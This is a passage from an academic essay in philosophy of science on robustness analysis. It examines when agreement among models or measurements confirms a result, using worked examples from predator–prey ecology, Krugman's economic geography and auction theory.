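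Stegenga and Menon therefore propose a condition that depends on the hypothesis. Two pieces of evidence E1 and E2, each of which supports H, must be independent of each other if H is true, and also if H is false:

Pr(E1 & E2 | H) = Pr(E1 | H) × Pr(E2 | H)
Pr(E1 & E2 | not-H) = Pr(E1 | not-H) × Pr(E2 | not-H)

When both equations hold, the two pieces of evidence together always support H more than either does alone. Both equations fail in the murder case, since 0.2 is less than 0.6 × 0.6 and 0.4 is more than 0.4 × 0.4.

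Only the equation for a false hypothesis deals with shared errors. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* defines independence between modelling assumptions using only the case in which R is true. The methods in the table satisfy that definition because they always report R when it is true, but a shared error can still prevent the probability of R from exceeding 0.952.

Different kinds of laboratory evidence can also share a source of error. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty described six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another. They included the substance's chemical composition, its molecular weight and the effects of several enzymes. All six relied on the same method of purifying the substance. Critics replied that the samples might contain up to 5 per cent protein, too little for the tests to detect, and that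 this protein might be causing the transformation. The hypothesis turned out to be true, but the critics were right that the six kinds of evidence shared a weakness.

Stegenga and Menon allow methods to have something in common. If both rely on a theory that is almost certain, such as wave optics, that does little harm. But they think researchers will often be unable to tell whether the two equations hold, and that the equations guarantee only some additional support even when they do. The equations do not justify the sort of confidence in atoms that philosophers draw from Perrin.

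### Dethier's case for treating models like instruments

Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, rejects Woodward's division. He compares an instrument reading to a "model report", which is the fact that a model represents its target in a certain way. To find out whether a falling object is travelling at about 10 metres per second after one second, someone can point a radar gun at it or calculate its speed from a model of gravity. Either result can raise the probability that the object is travelling at about that speed, if there is enough reason to trust that result.

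His argument has two premises:

1. Model reports are evidence about the world.
2. If they are evidence, then agreement among suitably varied model reports confirms a hypothesis, and how much it confirms depends on the same factors as for any other evidence.

The second premise relies on a theorem of probability. Let L(E) be Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | not-H), the factor by which evidence E multiplies the odds on H. Let S(H) be Pr(E1 & E2 | H) divided by Pr(E1 | H) × Pr(E2 | H), and define S(not-H) in the same way. S is 1 if the two reports are independent, and above 1 if they tend to occur together. Then

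L(E1 & E2) = [S(H) / S(not-H)] × L(E1) × L(E2)

For two methods in the table with q = 0.05, each L is 4.17, S(H) is 1 and S(not-H) is 1.53. Together the two reports multiply the odds by 11.4, compared with 17.4 if there were no correlation. In the murder case, each clue has an L of 1.5, but the ratio of S(H) to S(not-H) is only 0.22, so together the clues halve the odds. The theorem applies in the same way whether a report comes from a model or an instrument.

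In an early objection, Nancy Cartwright argued in 1991 that two instruments can both be right, but rival models of the same thing often contradict each other, so at most one of them can be true. Dethier replies that the theorem is about correlations between reports, and models with incompatible assumptions can still give accurate reports about the same quantity. For example, a Newtonian model of the solar system makes false assumptions but is accurate for many purposes.

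Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected in 2011 that the models in any real set share some idealizations, so their agreement confirms nothing until someone can remove those idealizations. Dethier accepts that shared idealizations may keep a hypothesis from becoming probable enough to count as knowledge. But agreement can still raise its probability, which is all that incremental confirmation requires. He adds that experiments can have the same problem if they all depend on a questionable instrument, and the 1944 work on DNA supports this point.

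Other critics say that a new derivation, unlike a new experiment, brings no new data. Dethier answers that a second experiment can help by adding data, which reduces random error, or by using a different instrument, which guards against bias in the first. Repeating an experiment a million times would remove nearly all the random error but none of the bias. Comparing models can guard against bias even if it adds no new data, and Dethier thinks this is the benefit that robustness is supposed to provide.

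### Whether a derivation is a report

These replies defend the second premise, but the first is less secure than Dethier thinks. He calls it "unassailable" because rejecting it would leave much successful science without support. For example, experimenters trust a pendulum with a small swing more than one with a large swing because a model implies that the smaller swing makes it more accurate. But he claims only that some model reports are evidence, and it does not follow that the reports of a particular set of ecological models are.

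Harris imagines weighing herself on scales from several manufacturers, all of which read 300 pounds. If she really weighs 300 pounds, her weight causes the readings and explains why they agree. Models do not measure anything through a causal process, so Harris denies that the truth of R would by itself explain their agreement.

Dethier's theorem requires only that a model be more likely to yield R if R is true than if R is false. It does not require a causal process. But once a modeller has written down the equations, what they imply does not depend on the world. The Lotka–Volterra equations would imply the Volterra principle even if poison made real predators thrive. The result can therefore carry information about real animals only through the modeller's reasons for choosing those equations.

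Astronomers have such reasons when they calculate the date of an eclipse. They fitted their model to observed positions of the planets and the moon, and would have fitted it differently if they had observed different motions. They have also checked its earlier predictions. The calculated date therefore depends on the real motions through the astronomers' work, and is a report in the sense Dethier needs. The return speed of a ball in a model without drag is not such a report, because modellers leave out drag for convenience, however much it slows real balls.

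Predator–prey models are somewhere in between. Their core reflects observation, since ecologists would have written different equations if predators did not live on their prey. But ecologists chose many of the other assumptions to make the mathematics easier. A derivation from such a model can be weak evidence for R if the observed part of the model contributes enough to the result.

A second model of this kind usually takes its core from the same observations as the first. Perrin's experiments with helium, by contrast, produced new observations that could have contradicted him. This difference is one of degree, so it does not refute Dethier, but it is a reason to expect more shared errors among models than among good experiments. Agreement between the two models is also less surprising if the modeller chose both sets of equations partly because they were easy to solve.

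Dethier too expects comparisons of models to be less useful in practice. As scientists learn more about something, they find more ways to measure it. Perrin, for example, needed Einstein's theory before he could use the drifting grains. But more knowledge makes it harder to build models that differ in interesting ways and still fit the facts. Scientists therefore tend to compare many models when they know little about the target, which is when each model deserves little trust.

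Orzack and Sober could accept all of Dethier's mathematics. In his terms, they object that a model known to be false is no more likely to yield R when R is true than when R is false. This objection holds for the ball without drag but not for the astronomers' model. Whether it holds for a predator–prey model depends on how much of the result comes from the core.

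## Weisberg's reply: conditional theorems about a shared causal core

Weisberg accepts that agreement among arbitrary models proves little, and replies to Orzack and Sober by changing the claim that needs support. They had asked whether agreement is evidence for the bare result, R. He puts a conditional in its place, which he calls a robust theorem. It joins a core structure, C, to a robust result, under a clause that limits it to cases where other things are equal:

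Other things being equal, if C obtains, then R will obtain.

For predators and prey, C is the condition that the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, while the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. R is that a general pesticide raises the number of prey and lowers the number of predators. The theorem is meant to cover sharks and cod, lynx and hares, and HIV and the cells it infects. It does not imply that any of these pairs satisfies C, so an ecologist can accept the theorem and still doubt that a general pesticide would increase the number of hares.

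A conditional like this can be true even if every model used to support it is false. "If the brakes fail, the car will not stop at the lights" may be true of a car whose brakes never fail. Similarly, a false assumption about how prey multiply makes a model that includes it false, but it does not count against a theorem that leaves that assumption out.

### Four steps to the Volterra principle

The first step is to find a result that the models share. Weisberg compares the number of predators per prey animal when both populations hold steady. In the Lotka–Volterra model this ratio is

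ρ = rb/m

and with a carrying capacity it is

ρ = r(abK − m)/(aKm)

He represents the pesticide as a cut in the prey's growth rate r and a rise in the predators' death rate m. Each change lowers ρ in both models. With the earlier figures, a poison that kills at a rate of 0.2 lowers ρ from 1 to 0.57 in the first model and from 0.8 to 0.41 in the second. ρ also falls in a third model, which limits how much each predator can eat.

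The next step is to find the structure that produces the shared result. In the Lotka–Volterra model, the steady number of predators is P = r/a and the steady number of prey is V = m/(ab). The number of predators depends on the prey's growth rate, r, but not on the predators' own death rate, m, while the number of prey depends on m but not on r. Harm to either species therefore changes the number of the other. Adding a carrying capacity makes the number of predators depend on m as well, which is why C contains the word "mostly". Weisberg takes this description of the core from a 1979 textbook by the ecologist Joan Roughgarden. He says that when models share equations, a theorist can isolate the common part and prove what follows from it, but that when they belong to different mathematical frameworks, the theorist may have to judge by experience whether their structures are relevantly similar.

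That judgement can be wrong. Weisberg and Reisman later described the core as "negative coupling", meaning that more predators reduce the prey and more prey increase the predators. Räz showed that the theorem is false in this form, because negative coupling does not specify how the growth of the prey depends on their own numbers. If prey multiply faster per head when there are more of them, as can happen in a small population, the poison may leave more predators per prey animal than before. His own general proof is about the ratio of predators to prey, and it assumes that crowding never speeds up prey growth and that predators catch more when prey are more common. It covers all three models of 2006. In his view, the models were therefore never really independent, and comparing them was useful mainly for finding the general proof.

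The third step is to interpret the mathematics as a description of real populations. This involves deciding, for instance, what counts as a poison and whether "abundance" means the steady number or the average over several years. The two are the same in the Lotka–Volterra model, but in the model where predators get full, the populations can go on cycling. Räz objects that Weisberg gives no argument that the steady number equals the average in that model. Without one, the calculation may describe a state that the populations never settle into.

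The last step is stability analysis, in which the theorist varies the situation to find out what breaks the link between C and R. Ideally, a list of exceptions then replaces the vague "other things being equal" clause. In one variation, which ecologists have argued over for decades, each predator's catch depends on the number of prey per predator, for example because predators get in one another's way. Räz left open whether the Volterra principle extends to such models.

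A worked example suggests that only half of it does. Suppose each predator catches 0.5q/(1 + 0.1q) prey per unit of time, where q is the number of prey per predator, and the other figures are the same as in the carrying-capacity model.

| | Before poison | After poison |
|---|---|---|
| Prey | 30 | 22 |
| Predators | 12 | 5.7 |
| Predators per prey animal | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The ratio shifts towards the prey as usual, but the prey decline too. When predators become scarcer, each survivor catches more, so the death rate of prey from predation drops by only 0.04, while the poison adds 0.2.

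The ratio in Weisberg's first step therefore holds up better than the theorem's wording, which says that prey become more numerous. He could answer that this system lacks the core, because predator deaths no longer "mostly control" the number of prey. Raising only the predators' death rate, from 0.5 to 0.7, increases the prey from 30 to just 32, compared with an increase from 10 to 14 in the original carrying-capacity model. That answer saves the theorem but makes it harder to apply. To establish C, the ecologist has to know how the catch changes as predators become scarcer, and not only that predators eat prey, which is true in both models.

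### Low-level confirmation

The first two steps establish mathematical facts. Weisberg introduces low-level confirmation to explain how a robust theorem can also be well supported as a claim about nature. Low-level confirmation is evidence that a mathematical framework can adequately represent a kind of phenomenon.

Weisberg's example is a biologist who watches a population for 20 generations and finds that it grows logistically, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches a carrying capacity. The biologist might reasonably predict that it will continue to do so, but a disease could arrive next year and refute the prediction. The disease would not refute the safer claim that if the population is growing logistically, the logistic model will continue to predict its size accurately. Weisberg considers this conditional claim almost certain, because biologists have already used this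 mathematics to make correct predictions.

He thinks robust theorems get their support in the same way. Ecologists have good reason to believe that coupled differential equations can represent relations between species, so they may treat a mathematical dependence of R on C as a causal dependence among animals. Comparing models provides none of that support. Weisberg writes, "Robustness analysis helps to identify robust theorems, but it does not confirm them." He kept this position when he restated the account in a 2013 book on modelling.

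The logistic example makes the support look stronger than it is. To say that a population is growing logistically is almost to say that the logistic equation describes it, so the safer claim could hardly be false. The condition in the Volterra theorem is much looser, and many different equations might satisfy it. Differential equations can represent predators equally well whether or not the predators interfere with one another. The general success of the framework therefore supports both kinds of model equally, even though their predictions differ on whether poison increases the prey. Something else, such as a proof like Räz's or observations of real populations, is needed to show that R follows whenever C holds.

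Houkes and Vaesen make a similar point in *Robust!* by asking what has received low-level confirmation. If it is a broad framework such as coupled differential equations, that gives no reason to single out the Lotka–Volterra equations within it. If it is a narrower family, such as the Lotka–Volterra models, the theorem is easier to apply to sharks and cod, but the analysis assumes the family is credible and cannot make it more so. If each individual model already has such support, comparing the models can add little to our trust in them. They find Weisberg's usage ambiguous, since he applies "low-level confirmation" both to the logistic model and to the whole class of models that use coupled differential equations.

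### From the theorem to a real population

Even if the theorem is certain, it does not predict what will happen in a particular sea or field. Weisberg says that to assert R of a real system, a scientist also needs evidence that the core is present and that no other cause pre-empts its effect. For a fishery, that means finding out how strongly predator deaths affect the number of prey, and checking that, say, a change in the food supply is not outweighing the effect of fishing.

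Let T be the theorem, and let N be the claim that nothing pre-empts the core. R follows from T, C and N together, so it can fail only if at least one of them does:

Pr(R) ≥ 1 − Pr(not T) − Pr(not C) − Pr(not N)

Suppose an ecologist assigns a probability of 0.05 to the theorem being false, 0.1 to the core being absent and 0.3 to another cause interfering. R then has a probability of at least 0.55. Proving the theorem beyond doubt would raise this lower limit only to 0.6. A field study that reduced the chance of interference from 0.3 to 0.1 would instead raise it to 0.75.

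Observing R directly would make the calculation unnecessary, but such observations can also be disputed. Räz notes that critics attacked the Adriatic fishery evidence on empirical and statistical grounds as early as 1927.

### Whether a varied set of models shows that the core is real

Scientists tend to use robustness analysis where data are scarce, so Weisberg offers a partial substitute for evidence about the core. He argues that if every model in a sufficiently varied set of models of a phenomenon contains the core, the real phenomenon very probably has a corresponding causal structure. Someone who then observes R in a real system can infer that the core is probably present and producing R.

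This is the weakest step in his account. Gravity is the only force in every thrown-ball model without drag, but air slows real balls.

Adding a model with drag would make the set more varied, but gravity would no longer be the only force in every model, so the inference would not apply. The same difficulty arises for any core. A set that includes serious rivals to the core fails Weisberg's condition, and a set without them may satisfy it only because the modellers chose to keep the core fixed.

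The inference can still work if the modellers' decisions depended on what nature is like. Suppose the core has an even chance of being real, and every modeller would include a real core with a joint probability of 0.95. If the core is not real, they might still all include it with a probability of 0.9 because it makes the equations easy to solve. Finding it in every model then raises the probability that it is real only from 0.5 to 0.51. If the probability that they would all include an unreal core were just 0.1, because observation would usually have led some of them to leave it out, the same finding would raise the probability that it is real to 0.90. In this calculation, the number of models and the differences between them matter only if they change how likely the modellers are to all include a real core or an unreal one.

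Observation guided ecologists when they put predation in their models, but the Volterra theorem requires something more specific, that predator deaths mostly control the number of prey. Many models meet this condition because ecologists chose a simple rule for how many prey the predators catch, and that choice is much weaker evidence about real animals than the decision to include predation.

Weisberg and Reisman's simulations of individual animals raise a related worry. In one early version, one or both species died out at every setting they tried. They abandoned it and obtained the Volterra principle after adding a carrying capacity. Houkes and Vaesen conclude that the principle served as a design requirement for the new model, so the model's agreement could not also test the principle. That seems a little harsh. Weisberg and Reisman needed both species to survive because the principle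 concerns populations that coexist, as real predators and prey often do. Coexistence alone does not guarantee that poison will favour the prey. Still, if modellers keep revising a model until it behaves in a familiar way, its agreement with older models is less surprising and so less informative.

### The credibility of the family

Houkes and Vaesen generalize the problem. Scientists must decide which models to consider before comparing them. If they consider only a restricted family, the comparison cannot show that the restriction was right. If they set no restriction, a shared result might reflect the limits of their search unless they have examined every conceivable model, which is impossible in practice. An unrestricted search may also find models that yield R but share no structure, in which case there is no core to infer.

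They illustrate this with weights joined by springs and sliding on a frictionless surface. A physicist might vary the stiffness of the springs, find some behaviour that all the models share, and then observe it in a real system. According to Houkes and Vaesen, the observation does not make the frictionless models as a family any more credible. This claim is too strong if friction would have made the behaviour less likely, because the observation would then favour the frictionless models. But the physicist can find that out only by examining models with friction, which the original comparison left out.

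Their longer example applies Lotka–Volterra equations to technology. New products often spread along an S-shaped curve, and some researchers explain this as competition with an older product, as when ballpoint pens displaced fountain pens. In 1995 Pier Paolo Saviotti and G. S. Mani simulated many competing technologies with equations of this type. Under strong competition and rapid innovation, technologies disappeared at least as fast as new ones arrived, across a range of growth rates and strengths of competition.

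Even if mobile phone models do vanish from the market quickly, it would be premature to conclude that competition is the cause. In the Bass model, another successful account, some consumers adopt a product on their own initiative and others imitate them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich derived that model from assumptions about how people learn from one another. Houkes and Vaesen suggest that such a mechanism might also explain a high rate of disappearance. Saviotti and Mani varied the strength of competition but did not compare competition with imitation. Houkes and Vaesen would therefore restrict the theorem to systems that competition models can represent. They say that the inference from a shift in fish numbers to Weisberg's core has the same form, and seems more convincing only because ecologists have better independent grounds for predator–prey models.

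### Varied models and varied evidence

A more ambitious defence would treat robustness analysis as a Bayesian argument from varied evidence. Derivations from different models would then support R the way different kinds of measurement do. The philosopher James Justus argued against this reading in 2012.

However, variety among models is not the same as variety among observations. Varied evidence for the Volterra theorem would come from different populations that have the core and have been exposed to a poison, such as insects in an orchard and fish in a lake. Twenty models of one fishery with different growth laws add no observations of a second fishery. Houkes and Vaesen think the differences that matter are those in the evidence on which the models rest. If ecologists had based one model on insect data and another on fish data, and both yielded R, the two sets of data might well support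 R better than either would alone.

Weisberg can accept this objection because he does not claim that agreement among models confirms the theorem. The objection is more damaging when he uses variety among models, in place of field data, as evidence that the shared causal core exists in nature.

### What Orzack and Sober keep

Weisberg's account answers Orzack and Sober's charge that robustness analysis is a way of confirming claims without looking at the world, because he holds that the confirmation comes from something else. Like Levins's reply, it also gives false models a use, which is to show what follows from a causal core that an ecologist already has reason to believe.

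Weisberg largely grants Orzack and Sober's point about R itself, however. To assert R, a scientist needs support for the theorem, the presence of the core and the absence of interference. Agreement among models confirms none of these unless one accepts the inference from a varied set of models to a real core, and that inference works only when observation has guided the modellers' choices. Orzack and Sober had likewise said that the plausibility of R depends on the data.

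Houkes and Vaesen allow that if a family of models is credible on other grounds and its members differ enough, their shared prediction may deserve some extra belief, and they suggest that Weisberg may underestimate this benefit. Lehtinen also thinks that agreement can help confirm a result, but by strengthening its indirect links to evidence, without making a robust theorem highly probable. Both proposals require some assurance that R comes from the credible part of the models and not from a false assumption they all share.

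## Testing which assumptions a result depends on

A modeller can test whether a result comes from the credible part of a model by keeping that part fixed, changing something else and deriving the result again. Kuorikoski and colleagues base their defence of robustness analysis on this procedure. They think it explains why economists, who can seldom test their models decisively, spend so much time deriving familiar results from slightly different assumptions.

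They sort assumptions by their role in a model. Substantial assumptions describe the causal mechanism of interest, so they correspond to the core, C. Galilean assumptions leave out an influence the modeller believes is real, as when an ecologist ignores the habitat's carrying capacity to study predation alone. Tractability assumptions are made only because the mathematics would be too hard without them. An example is the exact formula for how a predator's catch rises with the number of prey. The modeller hopes that the choice of formula doesn't affect the result, and can check by replacing it with another.

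### What a replacement shows

If A1′ is the replacement for A1, the reasoning runs:

C, A1 and A2 together imply R.
C, A1′ and A2 together imply R.
Therefore R does not need A1.

For predators and prey, A1 might be unlimited growth of the prey, A1′ a carrying capacity, A2 a catch proportional to the number of prey, and R the Volterra principle. Both sets of assumptions yield R, so R does not depend on unlimited growth. It may still depend on A2, which is in both models, or on something that A1 and A1′ have in common. For example, neither lets crowding speed up the growth of the prey, and Räz showed that if crowding does speed it up, the poison may favour the predators.

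A successful replacement makes it more likely that R comes from C, but is not evidence that C is true. The economist Robert Sugden objected that comparing models cannot justify inferences from models to the world. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen replied in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results* (2009) that modelling is a way of inferring conclusions from assumptions, and that robustness analysis assesses how reliable that inference is.

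Suppose an economist assigns a probability of 0.8 to C and 0.6 to the claim that C produces R wherever C is present. If these are independent, R has a probability of at least 0.48. If replacing assumptions raises the second probability to 0.9, this lower limit rises to 0.72. If C had a probability of only 0.1, the same replacements would raise the limit from 0.06 to 0.09.

### Why industry gathers in one region

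Kuorikoski and colleagues' main example is a 1991 model by the economist Paul Krugman. It has two identical regions, each with half of the farm workers, who cannot move. Factory workers can move. Factories produce more cheaply on a large scale, so each firm prefers to produce in one region and ship its goods to the other. A region with more factories offers a wider choice of goods without shipping costs, which attracts workers, and their spending attracts more factories. Competition between neighbouring firms and demand from farm workers in the other region encourage firms to spread out. Krugman found that industry gathers in one region when economies of scale are large, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap.

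Krugman needed some convenient formulas to solve his model. One describes consumers' preferences. In another, part of each shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg, which is unrealistic but meant he did not have to model a transport industry. In 2002 Ottaviano and colleagues used a different formula for preferences and made transport costs linear, and they reached the same main conclusions. So did other economists who changed the mix of skilled and unskilled labour that factories use. Kuorikoski and colleagues infer that the result depends on the realistic assumption that goods are costly to ship, and not on the melting.

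In 2004, Ottaviano and Thisse made one change that did affect the result, adding the transport costs for farm goods that Krugman's model had left out. Industry still gathered in one region at intermediate costs of shipping factory goods if farm transport costs were low, but it stayed dispersed if they were high. Kuorikoski and colleagues do not count this against the original model, because leaving out farm transport was a Galilean assumption and dropping it revealed an influence that may well be real. If the result had disappeared when the formula for preferences changed, they would have suspected that it was a product of the mathematics. They admit that modellers can misjudge which of these has happened.

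### Predators that limit their own numbers

The same procedure finds a limit to the Volterra principle. Predators may fight over territory or catch diseases from one another, so that their death rate rises with their own numbers. The term −cP² represents this self-limitation. If e is the death rate that the poison adds to both species, the equations become

dV/dt = rV − aVP − eV
dP/dt = abVP − mP − eP − cP²

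and the populations balance at

P = (r − e)/a
V = (m + e + cP)/(ab)

With the earlier figures (r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5), a poison with e = 0.2 has these effects:

| Self-limitation, c | Predators | Prey | Predators per prey animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 → 8 | 10 → 14 | 1.00 → 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 10 → 8 | 20 → 22 | 0.50 → 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 10 → 8 | 30 → 30 | 0.33 → 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 10 → 8 | 50 → 46 | 0.20 → 0.17 |

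When c is 0.2, the poison reduces the number of prey. It removes two predators, which lowers the remaining predators' death rate from crowding by 0.4, while the poison adds only 0.2. Their total death rate falls, so they need fewer prey to maintain their numbers.

In general, poison increases the prey only if c is less than a. An extra predator raises the death rate of the prey by a and the death rate of predators by c, so the principle fails when predators harm one another more than they harm their prey. This limit does not depend on unlimited growth. If g(V) is again any growth rate per head that crowding never increases, then at the balance point

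abV − (c/a)g(V) = m + e(1 − c/a)

The left-hand side increases with V, so more poison means more prey if c is below a and fewer if c is above a, provided some predators survive.

Boyce and colleagues write that the principle holds when ecologists add density dependence for the prey, the predators or both. They state the principle as an increase in the number of prey, and in this model that is correct only if self-limitation is weak. In their later work, Kuorikoski and colleagues state it as an increase in the number of prey relative to predators. That version holds here for every value of c, because

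V/P = [(m + e)/P + c]/(ab)

and poison raises m + e while lowering P. Whether the principle is robust to self-limitation therefore depends on which version one means.

It also depends on how one describes the core. The terms for predation are the same in every row of the table, so each species still affects the other in the same way. Harris states the principle as an increase in the number of prey, and applies it to any pair of species with negative coupling. The last row is a counterexample to this, unless the "other things being equal" clause excludes it. Weisberg's original description of the core, in which the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey, does better. In this model, a change in the prey's growth rate changes the number of prey c/a times as much as an equal change in the predators' death rate, so Weisberg's condition stops holding at c = a, exactly where the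 principle does.

The ecologist has learned from the test what to measure. But an ecologist who tried only c = 0.05 would have concluded that the principle still holds with self-limitation, so the test's outcome can depend on how strongly the modeller applies a new assumption.

### Idealizations that nobody has replaced

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova object in *Buyer beware* (2011) that some idealizations always remain. They require a modeller to discharge every false assumption before treating the core as a description of a real causal mechanism, but the assumptions that replace the false ones are usually false too. In *Robustness Redux*, Odenbaugh puts this as a dilemma. If the replacement is strictly true, the modeller did not need robustness, and if it is another idealization, robustness analysis cannot remove the worry.

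They illustrate the danger with a theorem about auctions. Suppose two bidders each have a private value for a painting, drawn at random between 0 and 100. In one auction the winner pays the winning bid, and in another the loser's bid. Both bring the seller about 33 on average, because bidders in the first auction offer less than the painting is worth to them. The averages stay equal under many changes to the rules, but they differ if the bidders' values are not independent, as when both are guessing at the same resale price.

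Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, in *Robustness Analysis Disclaimer*, reply that this is no counterexample. Economists learned that the theorem depends on independent values when somebody changed that assumption. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also cite Horn's model of how forests change, which assumes that new trees immediately replace dead ones. Horn tested that assumption but not the model's other false ones. Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that one such test is not enough to justify belief in the result. They think confidence grows gradually as a community of modellers replaces more assumptions.

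They reject the demand that every assumption be discharged, since "the only model that could do so would be reality itself." By that standard, a model that set the gravitational constant 0.3 per cent too low would not represent gravity at all. The example works against a demand for perfection, but physicists know that the error is small because they have a theory that shows how much it matters. Kuorikoski and colleagues recommend robustness analysis to economists because economics has no such theory, so an economist cannot assume that the remaining idealizations are as harmless as a slightly wrong constant.

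Fuller (2022), in *Robustness and Replication*, offers a different defence by comparing some idealizations to experimental controls. A physicist who drops a feather in a vacuum chamber deliberately creates conditions that don't hold outside it, in order to isolate the effect of gravity. A model that leaves out air drag can isolate gravity in the same way. The comparison works for Galilean assumptions, which remove a known influence, but it is less clear what a convenient formula for consumers' preferences would control for.

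Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also suspect that modellers choose assumptions that will preserve the theorem. Kuorikoski and colleagues suspect the opposite, because modellers have an incentive to show that their rivals' results are fragile. They had earlier noted that an economist who overturns a result by changing a crucial assumption, such as rationality, can publish in the most prestigious journals. That incentive helps only with assumptions that rivals know how to change. Kuorikoski and colleagues partly share the concern that a whole field may rely on a framework nobody questions, in which case no amount of robustness analysis would help.

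### Assumptions that change together

The reasoning from C, A1 and A2 requires the modeller to replace A1 without changing A2. Lisciandra (2017) argues in *Robustness analysis and tractability in modeling* that this is often difficult for tractability assumptions, because the mathematics depends on them. Some assumptions are easy to change separately. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, where dimes and pennies move around a checkerboard until they have enough neighbours of their own kind, a modeller can change the starting positions and nothing else. But an ecologist who wants to treat animals as individuals rather than as a continuous quantity may have to replace the differential equations with a simulation, which introduces many new assumptions.

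Lisciandra's other example is Krugman's iceberg model of transport costs. If a tenth of what remains of a shipment melts every 100 kilometres, a firm must send 1.11 units to deliver one unit over that distance and 2.87 units to deliver one over 1,000 kilometres, compared with 2.11 if the extra cost rose in a straight line. Critics find this accelerating rise implausible, but it follows from how the model relates price, quantity and distance, so an economist cannot simply substitute a cost that levels off with distance. Lisciandra quotes the economist Philip McCann, who considers it "almost impossible" to compare the model directly with models that use other transport costs.

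The model with linear costs suggests that this is too pessimistic, but Ottaviano and colleagues also changed the formula for preferences. Lisciandra regards comparing whole packages of assumptions as a different method that needs its own justification.

Predator–prey models show why it helps to change one assumption at a time. One model includes a carrying capacity, and another instead includes self-limitation among predators. In both, the populations settle to steady sizes. The carrying capacity stabilizes the first model, and self-limitation stabilizes the second. Their shared account of predation does not by itself produce stability, because the Lotka–Volterra model has the same account and its populations cycle endlessly. A modeller who compared only the first two models might wrongly conclude that predation makes populations settle.

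Agreement between the two packages shows that numbers can stay steady without a carrying capacity, and that they can stay steady without self-limitation, but not that the assumptions the packages share are enough on their own. Weisberg and Reisman's simulations need the same caution, because they changed the mathematical framework and added a carrying capacity at the same time.

*Models Don't Decompose That Way* raises the more radical objection that many of the best scientific models do not divide into an accurate part and an idealized part. If so, there may be no separate core to hold fixed. This seems a greater threat to Krugman's model than to predator–prey equations. In Krugman's model, the assumption of iceberg transport costs also keeps the demand equations simple, whereas an ecologist can add a term for self-limitation to the predator–prey equations and leave the predation terms alone.

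### A failed condition and a smaller claim

Kuorikoski and colleagues originally wanted their tests to work like agreement among independent instruments. But whether assumptions C and A1 imply result R is a matter of logic, not chance, so they defined independence by what a modeller believes before doing the derivations. If the modeller takes R to be true of the target, learning that one model yields R should not change the probability they assign to the next model yielding it.

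Harris shows that models with a shared core fail this condition too, as they fail unconditional independence, even if they share no false assumptions.

Suppose a modeller knows that R is true. She gives a probability of 0.4 to the core yielding R whatever the auxiliaries are, and 0.1 to a false assumption shared by all the models doing so instead. She gives the remaining 0.5 to the result depending on the auxiliaries that vary, in which case each model independently has a 0.4 chance of yielding R. Overall, the first model has a 0.7 chance of yielding R. If it does, the second model's chance rises to 0.83, so the condition fails, as Harris says.

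| Models that have yielded R | Core responsible | Shared false assumption responsible | Varied auxiliaries responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the 2024 note *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, Lehtinen accepts this criticism and uses it as a defence. The modeller expects the second model to yield R because the first result made it more likely that the core is responsible, so the reasoning that violates the condition also strengthens the link from C to R. In the table, the probability that the core is responsible rises from 0.40 to 0.57 and then 0.69. Lehtinen now claims only this kind of incremental gain, which doesn't require the auxiliaries to be independent of each other. The gain is larger if the modeller had seriously suspected the auxiliary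 that the test rules out, and tiny if the modeller already thought it irrelevant. Lehtinen has also proposed rules for updating beliefs on new derivations.

As with measurements that share a source of error, further agreement among models that share a false assumption can raise the probability of the core only so far. Each successful derivation supports the core and the shared assumption equally, so the core stays four times as probable as the assumption, and these derivations can't raise its probability above 0.80. If a model without the shared assumption also yielded R, and had only a 0.4 chance of doing so if that assumption were responsible, the probability of the core would rise from 0.80 to 0.91.

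For high confidence, Lehtinen therefore requires Absolute Independence, meaning that every assumption in the family is either true or demonstrably irrelevant to R. Not every false assumption has to be replaced with a true one, since replacing it with another false one can also show that it is irrelevant. The standard is still very demanding. Lehtinen agrees with Harris and Roman Frigg that robustness arguments are somewhat questionable for global climate models. These models contain a great many interconnected assumptions, while climate policy needs high confidence in their shared prediction of warming.

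Harris also raises an objection that the table does not answer. "R depends on C" can mean that models containing C yield R, or that C produces R in the actual world. Derivations directly test only the first claim, and Harris argues that Kuorikoski and colleagues move from the first to the second without justification. For example, if every model in a family assumed that predators can eat without limit, the resulting theorem would not obviously apply to any real predator, no matter how many other formulas the modellers replaced.

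To apply even the smaller claim to a real population, an ecologist therefore still needs both observations that support the core and reasons to think the remaining idealizations matter little.

### Choosing what to replace

Harris considers a revised condition, under which the modeller takes for granted that C produces R in the world, not merely that R is true. Models with a common core come closer to meeting this condition, but Harris thinks they would usually still fail it, because they tend to share tractability assumptions as well. Also, two formulas for a predator's catch may both be strictly false but not equally good. If at most one of them is adequate, a modeller who learns that the first yields R has some reason to think it is the adequate one, and so to expect less of the second.

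Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness*, uses the point about better and worse formulas to ask when the test is appropriate. Following Woodward, Fuller recommends it when several values of an assumption are equally acceptable. For example, in some economic models of how much people care about one another's gains, the evidence does not single out one set of values, and the right values probably differ between people and situations. An economist should worry if a result holds for only a few of these sets of values. But the gravitational constant has one stable, roughly known value, so physicists don't worry that predictions of the planets' positions fail when someone changes it.

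Many tractability assumptions are more like the constant. Newton treated each planet as if it were the only one orbiting the sun, because the mathematics for handling several did not yet exist. Once it did, the remedy was to include the other planets rather than try a different false assumption. Fuller concludes that calling an assumption a tractability assumption explains why a modeller made it, but does not settle whether to vary it or correct it. For self-limitation among predators, the answer may be to do both. Varying c shows that the principle fails when c exceeds a, and an ecologist can then try to find out whether c exceeds a in a given population.

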